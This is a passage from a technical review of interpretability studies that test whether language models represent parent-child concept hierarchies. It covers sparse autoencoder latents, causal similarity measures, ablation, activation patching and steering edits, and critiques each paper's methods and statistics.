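The ratios may come from how they were calculated rather than from the network. If Kendiukhov computed them from effect sizes, as with the edges, two unrelated latents would also give a ratio below 1. If their effects add, are equally large, and vary independently between cells, the joint change has twice the mean of a single latent's change but only √2 times the standard deviation, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For three latents it is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Both are close to the reported figures, and a group that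 mixed two biological pathways gave much the same ratios as the groups from a single pathway. A joint effect smaller than the sum is therefore weak evidence that latents share a parent.

### Three measures of similarity

Causal edges show which latents a source affects. To compare a parent with its child, we also need a measure of whether two latents have the same effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three kinds of similarity. They developed them to compare latents from two dictionaries, but the definitions also work for two latents in the same one. With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the first two are

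$$s_{dec} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad s_{act} = \frac{E[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\,E[f_k^2]}}$$

where *E* is the average over inputs. Decoder similarity compares directions, and activation similarity compares when and how strongly the latents are active. For causal similarity, let *Y*(*x*) be the result of running the remaining layers on *x*. This could be the logits, or the activations of later latents. Ablating latent *j* changes the result by *δ*<sub>j</sub>, and causal similarity compares these changes:

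$$\delta_j(x) = Y(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - Y(x), \qquad s_{caus} = \frac{E[\delta_j \cdot \delta_k]}{\sqrt{E\lVert \delta_j \rVert^2 \; E\lVert \delta_k \rVert^2}}$$

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even in dictionaries with perfect reconstruction. If all activations lie along one direction, one latent could cover the weak activations and another the strong ones. They would share a decoder direction but never be active together, so their decoder similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity 0. If every activation instead contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, with one latent for each, the latents are always equally active, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

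The link to causal similarity goes through the Jacobian *J*, the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of *Y* changes with each entry of *x*. For small edits, ablating latent *j* changes the result by about −*f*<sub>j</sub>*Jd*<sub>j</sub>. If *J* is the same for every input, causal similarity splits into two factors:

$$s_{caus} \approx s_{act} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

The second factor compares the decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect if *J* maps both to the same vector, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. For example, two siblings may share a large parent component and differ only in the sign of a small component. If *J* maps the parent component to zero, ablating one sibling has the opposite effect to ablating the other.

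In a real network, *J* varies with the input, so the factorisation no longer holds exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a similar upper bound for that case, with each input weighted by the network's sensitivity to the two directions.

### A parent and child that are always active together

Suppose dogs are the only animals in the test texts, and an ideal dictionary has one latent for *v* and another for *r*<sub>dog</sub>. The two latents are then active on exactly the same texts.

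| Similarity of parent and child | Network H | Network F |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 |

In H the two ablations lower different outputs, so their effects are perpendicular. In F they have the same effect. If cats were as common as dogs, activation similarity would fall to 0.71. Causal similarity would still be 0 in H, but it would be 0.71 in F, the highest value the bound allows. The experimenter should therefore compare causal similarity with activation similarity, because a causal similarity of 0.71 may be the maximum.

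Absorption distorts this measure too. On dog text with δ = 0.5, the parent and child latents already have a causal similarity of 0.45 in H. With complete absorption, the parent latent is inactive, so the similarity has no meaningful value. Suvorikova and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a general feature raises an output and a specific one lowers it. One dictionary represents them separately, while another has a single latent for both wherever the specific feature occurs. The specific latent and the merged latent are active on the same tokens, but their causal similarity is −1 because ablating the specific latent raises the output and ablating the merged one lowers it.

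Siblings are harder to compare. If no text activates both the "dog" and "cat" latents, their activation similarity and causal similarity are both zero, regardless of how the later layers respond. Comparing siblings requires first averaging each latent's effects over the texts that activate it.

Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments measure activation similarity, so they don't show how often causal similarity differs from it. They trained five dictionaries of 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, changing only the random seed. Only 1.1 percent of latents had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in another dictionary, but about 30 percent had an activation similarity that high. The gap is partly due to chance overlap, since 16 of the 64 latents were active on every token.

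They also matched whole dictionaries by dividing each latent's energy, its average squared activation, among similar latents in the other dictionary. In one case, the matching assigned nearly 99 percent of the energy of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" to a single counterpart, but this made up only 55 percent of the counterpart's energy. Coverage between a child and its parent is asymmetric in much the same way. The researchers warn that such fractions don't establish that matched latents have equal effects on the output.

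In larger dictionaries for three models, the weakest latents held 10 percent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total mismatch. Child latents are active less often than their parents, so they may have less energy and may therefore depend more on the training seed.

### When a latent's effect depends on context

Both causal edges and causal similarity average over inputs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined the variation that such averages can hide. They removed the same latent in many contexts, recorded the change in the logits each time, and analysed how these changes were distributed. If a latent has one consistent effect, the changes lie along a single direction. For other latents, the changes lie along one axis but vary in sign, form several groups, fill a space of a few dimensions, or have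 no simple structure.

The study applied three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each to Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. One was standard, one limited the number of active latents, and one was nested. Hoang and colleagues studied two kinds of latents, comparing the reconstruction with and without each latent. Value-like latents, which they chose with RAVEL, carry facts such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern.

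| Latents analysed or selected | Standard | Limited | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city, active in at least eight contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Copying a pattern | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Applying a made-up rule | 78 | 22 | 20 |

Very few latents of either kind had an effect along a single direction. Value-like latents had structured effects, usually spread over several directions, more often than pointer-like latents, whose effects were mostly diffuse. The value-like group may be less uniform than its name suggests. Before the eight-context filter, the selection for the standard dictionary included 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the total, and they probably don't all represent countries.

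The prompts in the rule task state invented parent-child relations, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them to new names. The latents that recurred in this task had no consistent effect on particular words, as one would expect if they help the model look up whichever category the prompt gives. A network could therefore use a hierarchy stated in the prompt without having a fixed direction for each parent.

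The same analysis could help distinguish H from F. In H, removing *v* always lowers "animal" alone, so the parent's cloud lies along one direction. In F, removing *v* lowers "animal" and "dog" on dog text, and "animal" and "cat" on cat text, so the cloud has a separate direction for each child, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two. Later latents are better than logits for this comparison because, even if a layer reads "animal" separately, subsequent layers may use it to promote "barks" in one context and "meows" in another, which would make the logit changes look like those in F.

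These results also show that a missing causal edge does not rule out a strong effect. Kendiukhov's rule excludes any target that moves in different directions on different inputs, even if every change is large. A parent whose effects vary with context could have few edges even though later layers depend on it heavily.

### Predicting effects from activations

Since ablating every latent is expensive, researchers often choose latents by how closely their activations follow some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that such scores generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. The proof adds a term to the network's response that is zero on every observed activation but not on edited ones. In our example, the term could be

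$$\lambda\,(v - r_{dog} - r_{cat}) \cdot x$$

This is zero on dog text, cat text and unrelated text, so adding it to H's "animal" output doesn't change the network's behavior on any of them. But removing *v* from dog text now lowers the output by 1 + λ instead of 1. Since λ can be any number, we can't determine the size or the sign of the effect by observation alone.

This argument holds only if the edit points outside the space spanned by differences between observed activations. The edit nearly always did so in the paper's evaluation, which compared at most 11 prompts at a time. A large enough collection of texts might span every direction, and the added term would then be visible on some of them. Testing on those texts would still not determine how the network responds to combinations that no text produces, such as *v* alone, and H and F differ on exactly those combinations.

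The paper also breaks down the gap between the effect a linear probe predicts and the actual first-order effect of an edit. One part comes from nonlinear response curves, and another from edits that are largest on the inputs where the network is most or least sensitive. The part most relevant to hierarchies comes from omitted variables, which are other parts of the activation that vary with the latent. Suppose that dog text, cat text and unrelated text are equally common. In H, a regression of the "animal" output on the "dog" latent gives a slope of 0.5, because "animal" is always present with dogs and only half the time without them. So the regression predicts that ablating "dog" will lower "animal" by 0.5, but the true effect is zero.

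The researchers tested gradients as an alternative. A single backward pass gives the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each entry of the activation. They used 11 tasks and four model-dictionary pairs drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 percent.

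The probe's rate is well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, possibly because it uses only the last token. It predicts exactly zero for a latent that is never active at that token, which matches neither sign.

In an example chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Predictions from the gradient were close to both results.

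The high sign accuracy suggests a way to search for causal edges in language models with little compute. The experimenter could take the gradient of a later latent instead of an answer's probability, then confirm the largest predicted effects by ablation. This search would miss later latents that an ablation switches on, because a latent that is inactive on a text has a gradient of zero there.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

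A direction can also fail to change the output for reasons unrelated to whether later layers read it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate these reasons. They represent a concept by a set of words, written as a vector *w* that is 1 for those words and 0 for all others. If *p* is the model's distribution over the next word and *J* is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, adding a small vector *u* changes the total probability of the concept's words by about

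$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Ju)}_{\text{capacity}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma_p(w)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \cdot \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(w, Ju)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

where σ is a standard deviation, and *p* weights both it and the correlation. Capacity measures how much the direction changes the model's prediction in any way. Responsiveness depends only on the context. If the concept's words have total probability *P*, it equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), which is 0.5 when *P* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *P* is 0.0001. Alignment measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

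Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could make an edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. When edits were weak enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5 percent. So if adding an "animal" direction has no effect in a sentence about tax law, the context may be why. Later latents don't have this limit, because an edit can change them even when no animal word can follow.

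Capacity is the only one of the three factors that measures whether the rest of the network depends on a direction. In a typical context, it was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1 percent of the activation's dimensions, and these directions changed from one context to another. Subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept gave directions with 90 percent more capacity than random ones, while linear probes gave directions with only 38 percent more. A difference of averages is therefore probably a better first estimate than a linear probe of a parent direction that the network uses.

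But high capacity doesn't show that the network reads a parent separately. On dog text, both *v* and *r*<sub>dog</sub> affect the outputs of H and of F. To distinguish the two networks, one has to compare the effects of the two directions, which Shafran and Geva's equations make possible. Capacity is the square root of *u*<sup>T</sup>*Gu*, where *G* is a matrix that combines *J* with the word probabilities. The same matrix gives the correlation between the logit changes that two directions produce:

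$$\frac{v^T G\, r_{dog}}{\sqrt{(v^T G\, v)\,(r_{dog}^T\, G\, r_{dog})}}$$

A value near 1 means that the parent and the child residual change the prediction in the same way. The measure is close to causal similarity for a single text. A moderate value at the output would be hard to interpret, because predictions of words such as "dog" may depend on both directions even in a network that reads them separately.

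### Shared and separate targets among siblings

Finding that the "dog" and "cat" latents share the later targets of "animal" and also have targets of their own isn't enough to show that a network uses the hierarchy, though one might expect this pattern if it does. Suppose that a later layer has latents for "animal", "dog" and "cat", which respond to the outputs of H or F. If the "dog" and "cat" latents in the earlier layer have fully absorbed *v*, zeroing either one also changes the later "animal" latent, so the siblings share that target in both networks. If the experimenter instead removes only the child residuals, the siblings share "animal" as a target in F but share no targets in H, so shared targets are then evidence against the network reading the parent separately.

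A set of general targets that depends on *v* alone would show separate reading. Removing *v* should change the same later latents on text about dogs, cats and horses, and leave the latents specific to each animal unchanged. Removing the child residual for one animal should change the latents specific to that animal and leave the shared ones unchanged.

Siblings could share targets for two other reasons, which the experimenter would need to rule out. First, the residual stream carries the siblings' common component to any later encoder that responds to it. Second, some latents are affected by most sources. In Kendiukhov's first study, the most connected latents in Geneformer's layer 16 were each affected by 88 to 93 of the 120 sources, so even unrelated sources would share them. The experimenter should therefore compare the overlap between siblings with the overlap between latents from different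 families that are active about as often as the siblings and have about as many edges.

None of the studies discussed so far has made this comparison for a parent and its children in a language model. The single-cell studies trace edges between latents but don't group the source latents into families, and the studies of language models in this area measure logits or probabilities. The test looks feasible, since Marks and colleagues have used gradients to trace circuits of latents in language models. A family with ten children would need only two edits per text, one to *v* and one to the residual of the child that the text mentions, plus the matched controls.

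## Causal tests of concept hierarchies without a sparse dictionary

Absorption, hedging and over-splitting are faults of sparse dictionaries, so an experimenter can avoid them by not using one. The experimenter starts from a known hierarchy, such as cities within countries, and edits the model's activations directly. This still requires estimating the directions to edit, but the experimenter can do so from labelled examples.

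### A linear map from Osaka to Japan

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) derived parent directions from the model's own computation. Their five hierarchies covered locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Many of the names span several tokens, so the geometric analysis of single-token WordNet concepts couldn't have included them. For each model, the researchers kept only the parent-child pairs that it identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

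They fitted a separate map for each step of each hierarchy, such as city to country or country to region. Each map needed only eight examples:

1. They ran the model on a prompt about a child, such as Osaka, and recorded *s*, the activation at the last token of its name. In Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12.
2. They recorded *o*, the average activation over the tokens of the parent's name, in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 21.
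3. They computed the Jacobian of *o* with respect to *s* and averaged it over the examples. This gave a matrix *W* and an offset *b* with *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.
4. For each parent, they ran the map backwards and scaled the average result to length 1.

$$v_{Japan} \propto \text{mean}\big(W^{\dagger}(o_{Japan} - b)\big)$$

Here *W*<sup>†</sup> is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of *W*. The result is a direction in the child's layer that represents "part of Japan". Scores peaked when *W*<sup>†</sup> kept about 150 to 250 directions, in models whose activations have between 3,072 and 5,120 entries.

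The researchers tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy held out from training. For example, they trained the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. They decoded a child's parent by choosing the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave the right parent for 52 percent of research topics and 93 percent of organizations, with the other domains in between. Each step has its own map, so the results for different steps can contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the maps gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region.

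### Giving a city a different country

To test whether the vectors affect the model's answers, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the old parent's vector and added a new one at the last token of the child's name:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \lVert h \rVert \,(v_{new} - v_{old})$$

They made this edit at every layer and counted it as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The edit changed the model's prediction from India to Japan for Silvassa and from baseball player to soccer player for Hank Aaron, but the prediction for LeBron James remained basketball player.

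The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of prompt. One lists the possible parents for the model to choose from, and the other is an unfinished sentence such as "Osaka is part of". The simpler baseline uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector.

| Domain | Multiple choice: learned map | Multiple choice: average of children | Sentence: learned map | Sentence: average of children |
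|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 42% | 84% | 72% |
| Research topics | 33% | 5% | 57% | 24% |
| Persons | 64% | 10% | 92% | 70% |
| Organizations | 57% | 7% | 87% | 54% |
| Organisms | 57% | 18% | 80% | 55% |

The learned map did better throughout, but the prompt mattered about as much as the method. The prompt mattered even more in Qwen3 14B, where the map's success rate for persons was 28 percent with multiple choice and 78 percent with sentences. The researchers suggest, based on the low multiple-choice rates, that the representations that influence this model's predictions may not be linear. The sentence results make that explanation less likely, since the same linear method worked much better there. In this model, the average of the children beat the map for locations with sentences, by 79 to 71 percent.

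A success doesn't always mean that the model now represents the city as belonging to the new country. If an edit destroyed all information about the city, the two countries' probabilities would depend only on the rest of the prompt, and the new country would be more probable in perhaps half of the cases. The baseline's low success rates on multiple-choice prompts suggest that this didn't happen often there. Using a random vector of the same length would be a better check, particularly for the sentence prompts.

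At moderate strength, this edit could distinguish H from F because it combines France with what is specific to Osaka, a combination that ordinary text doesn't produce. H would output "France", while F, which has a detector for each city, would output no country.

At high strength, the vector for France activates F's detectors for French cities by itself, so F also outputs "France". Sakata and colleagues edited every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so even small edits at each layer can add up to a large one. Their success rates therefore show that the parent vectors control the answer, but they don't distinguish H from F.

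The researchers report only the relative probability of the two parents, so the success rates don't show what else the edit changed. Measuring the model's other answers would help. If the model still correctly named the castle in Osaka after placing the city in France, the edit would have changed the parent and left the child intact. One could also ask the model for the continent, as with the country edits in RAVEL.

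### Transfer between domains

Sakata and colleagues then trained a map in one domain and applied it in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains, but the edits succeeded far less often, and for some pairs almost never. The directions of *W* that respond to the child's activation also overlapped less between domains than within one. So a map learned from locations can still help identify an athlete's profession, but its vectors are of little use for changing the model's answer.

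This also matters for interpreting the results within a domain. As in the earlier steering example, the vector could be the sum of two perpendicular directions, *c* and *w*, where only *c* varies in ordinary text and only *w* affects later layers. Decoding would then rely on *c* and the edit on *w*. A vector derived from a Jacobian is more prone to this problem than an average of activations, because the Jacobian measures what later layers respond to, whether or not ordinary text varies in that direction. The transfer results fit this picture if *c* is partly shared between domains and *w* isn't. They also fit Shafran and Geva's analysis, in which a readable direction can have too little capacity to change the prediction.

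The paper reports as its main result that the hierarchies have similar shapes in different domains. The researchers treated each domain's parent vectors as a cloud of points and recorded the distances at which the points merge into clusters and form loops. Comparing these records gave an average distance of 1.88 between two domains and 4.87 between a domain and a collection of nouns from ordinary text. But the parent vectors had been through a low-rank map and scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns' vectors were activations taken directly from the model. This difference could account for some of the gap. The comparison also involves no edit, so it supports only the summary claim.

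### Patching nouns of different granularity

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, asked where in a model general and specific concepts have their effects. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs no learned direction, because the experimenter copies the whole activation. One of their examples works as follows:

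1. In the source run, the model reads "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel", and the experimenter saves the activation at "Bagel" in each layer.
2. In the original run, the model reads "The color of a cherry is", and the experimenter records the logit of "brown".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the cherry prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at "cherry" in one layer with the one saved from "Bagel".

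The effect at layer ℓ is the rise in the logit of "brown". To summarise the effects, the researchers took the five layers where they were largest and computed a weighted average of the layer numbers, which they call the centre of gravity:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j}}$$

If layers 8 to 12 had the largest effects, all equal, the centre would be 10. The researchers averaged the centres of all the nouns in each concept, then compared each general concept with the more specific ones directly below it. The nouns came from WordNet, but xAI's Grok-3 model arranged them into hierarchies and wrote the prompts. One person checked the result and corrected fewer than 4 percent of the answers.

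The table shows how often the specific concept had the earlier centre. If order were unrelated to granularity, we would expect about 50 percent.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

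Almeida and colleagues report in summary that specific concepts came first in about 61 to 78 percent of cases, a range that covers 12 of the 18 combinations. One of their two statistical tests, which accounts for the size of the differences, was significant in 16 combinations. The other, which only counts how often the specific concept came first, was significant in 14. Trees in Llama-2-7B show a clear trend in the opposite direction.

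The *p*-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests treat every parent-child pair as independent, but the tree data have only six parents, with an average of 7.5 children each. If one parent's centre happens to be late, nearly all its children count as earlier. The effective number of comparisons for trees may therefore be closer to six than to 45. Word frequency may also affect the order. For animals and food, the researchers found a significant association between the two in six of 12 combinations.

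They also patched single attention heads, using the vector each head passes on from the noun. Specific concepts came first on both tests in only six of 18 combinations. In seven others, both *p*-values were above 0.95, which points to the reverse order. The researchers conclude that concepts are spread across heads. That may be right, but a noisy measure would also give such inconsistent results. For trees in Mistral-7B, too few heads had a noticeable effect for the researchers to check whether the measure was stable.

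Even the results for whole layers are weak evidence about parent directions. Copying the "Bagel" activation in an early layer is almost the same as writing "bagel" in the prompt, so the later layers can find the colour as usual. In a late layer, the patch may fail because the model has already moved the information to the last token, as Gemma-2-2B did with the first letters of words. An early centre could therefore mean that the information leaves the noun early, even if the model doesn't store it any earlier.

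If the order is real, it fits F somewhat better than H, because F computes "animal" only after its child detectors have run. But the experiment measures properties such as colour and doesn't remove a specific concept to test whether the general one depends on it. A network could compute "dog" early and "animal" late without using "dog" to compute "animal".

### Passing a property from birds to robins

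If a model has learned that robins are birds, it should infer that what is true of birds is true of robins. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested this with made-up properties. A typical question was whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The model can't have learned the answer from text, so it has to use a relation between the two categories.

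That relation might be membership or just similarity. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people more readily extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds. The four language models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. For a property of garden tools, Gemma-2-9B gave "yes" a relative probability of 0.99 for shovels, 0.76 for hoses, 0.55 for spears and 0.01 for ham. By the similarity measure used, spears resemble garden tools more than hoses do, although spears aren't garden tools.

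To find what produced these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a subspace of the activation and replaces only that part with the corresponding part from another run:

$$x' = x_{base} + P\,(x_{source} - x_{base})$$

Here *P* projects a vector onto the learned subspace. Suppose the base prompt asks whether an orchid is a kind of bird, and the source prompt asks whether a robin is. If the subspace carries the answer to "is B a kind of A?", the edit should change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Training adjusts the subspace so that edits produce the predicted answers, and the score is the share of new pairs for which they do.

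A flexible method may find a subspace that forces any answer, so the researchers also trained it to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Scores were always lower in this control. The edits worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers then tested the learned subspaces on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as members that are unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. They measured similarity in two ways, using the contexts in which words appear and people's judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out.

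| Model | Word contexts: all pairs | Word contexts: conflicting pairs | Human judgments: all pairs | Human judgments: conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop that the models' representations entangle similarity and membership. The subspaces clearly carry some information about similarity. But a subspace that carried only similarity would give the wrong prediction for nearly every conflicting pair and score close to zero, so scores of 0.63 to 0.85 mean that membership has more influence than similarity.

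"Entangled" may also be too strong, because the training data could have caused part of the drop. Judging by the sizes of the training sets, similarity agreed with membership in about 67 percent of pairs under the human measure, where the drop was large, but in only 51 percent under the word-context measure, where it was small. A subspace trained on pairs where the two usually agree may include both, even if the model represents them separately. Training on equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting pairs would help settle this.

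Membership also has a direction, since a robin is a kind of bird but not the reverse. The researchers took edits that had changed "no" to "yes" and reversed the order of the nouns. With edits at the second noun, in pairs chosen with the human measure, Gemma-2-2B still answered "yes" in 77 percent of cases, but Gemma-2-9B did so in only 7 percent. The larger model's subspace therefore seems to represent something closer to "is a kind of" than to "is related to". A different prompt lowered the smaller model's figure to 27 percent, so its result depends on the wording.

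These experiments show that the model's judgment about membership affects its answer, but not how the model makes that judgment. By the second noun, the model has already read both categories. It could compare an "animal" component in "dog" with the word "animal", as H might, or look up a stored list of animals. The learned subspace would hold the same yes or no either way. Because the subspace is trained for its effect on the output, it may also include directions the model hardly uses on ordinary text.

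### A category direction that matters most where it is least clear

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, gives a reason to be careful about editing a single layer chosen because the categories are easiest to see there. In all six models tested, activations for numbers on opposite sides of a digit-count boundary, such as 9 and 10, were further apart than the sizes of the numbers would predict. This pattern was clearest in the middle and later layers.

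Cacioli then trained a probe to tell single-digit from two-digit numbers, added its direction to the activations of Llama-3-8B, and asked the model which of two numbers was larger. The table gives the absolute change in the gap between the logits of the two answers, which serves as the measure of confidence.

| Layer | Category direction | Random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
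| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The effect at layer 5 is substantial, about as large as the model's ordinary difference in confidence between pairs of numbers that cross the boundary and pairs that don't. At layer 16, where the category structure is much clearer, the effect is about 35 times smaller. (The paper gives a factor of 60, which fits layer 27 better.) The edit raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8.

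Cacioli concludes that the later layers' geometry is causally inert, but the edits may not have been equally strong across layers. Their size depended on the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe needs smaller weights when two categories are further apart, so doubling the distance between them makes the edit roughly half as long, and about a quarter as long relative to that distance.

The ratio to random directions is a fairer comparison, because both edits had the same length within each layer. It falls from 70 to 11 between layers 5 and 16, a much smaller drop, then rises to 34 at layer 23. The later layers may therefore use the direction more than the raw numbers suggest. The experiment also covers only one model and one question, and later layers could use digit count for something other than comparing numbers. The result is still a good reason to test several layers, with edits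 scaled to the distance between the categories in each layer.

### What carries over to a dictionary

These direct edits can reveal a dependence that edits to a dictionary's latents miss. For example, if the dictionary's "Osaka" latent has absorbed "Japan", zeroing the "Japan" latent changes nothing in a prompt about Osaka, but subtracting the learned vector for Japan may still change the model's answer.

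A successful direct edit doesn't show that any particular dictionary has found the same parent. The dictionary may have no latent for it, as with most of the repeated names in the study by Makelov and colleagues, or it may have linked the right latent to the wrong children. One could compare the latent's decoder direction with the parent vector from Sakata and colleagues, but a low cosine would be hard to interpret. If their vector is *c* + *w*, where *c* and *w* are orthogonal and equally long, even a latent whose decoder direction matches *c* exactly has a cosine of only 0.71 with it.

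Comparing effects would be more informative. The experimenter could replace the "Japan" latent's direction with the "France" latent's in the same prompts, scaled to the length of the learned vectors, and compare the success rates with those of the learned vectors. If the latents did as well as the learned vectors, that would support those two latents as parents, but not their links to "Osaka" or "Paris". Testing the links requires cities that the dictionary and the known hierarchy assign to different parents.

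A failed direct edit doesn't refute a dictionary's hierarchy, because people chose the categories being tested. A model might group cities by language or climate and make little use of continents. The dictionary could have found those groups correctly, and an experiment based on a standard list of continents would still find no effect. Known hierarchies also cover only a small part of what a large dictionary represents, and nobody has a list of the correct parents for many of its latents.
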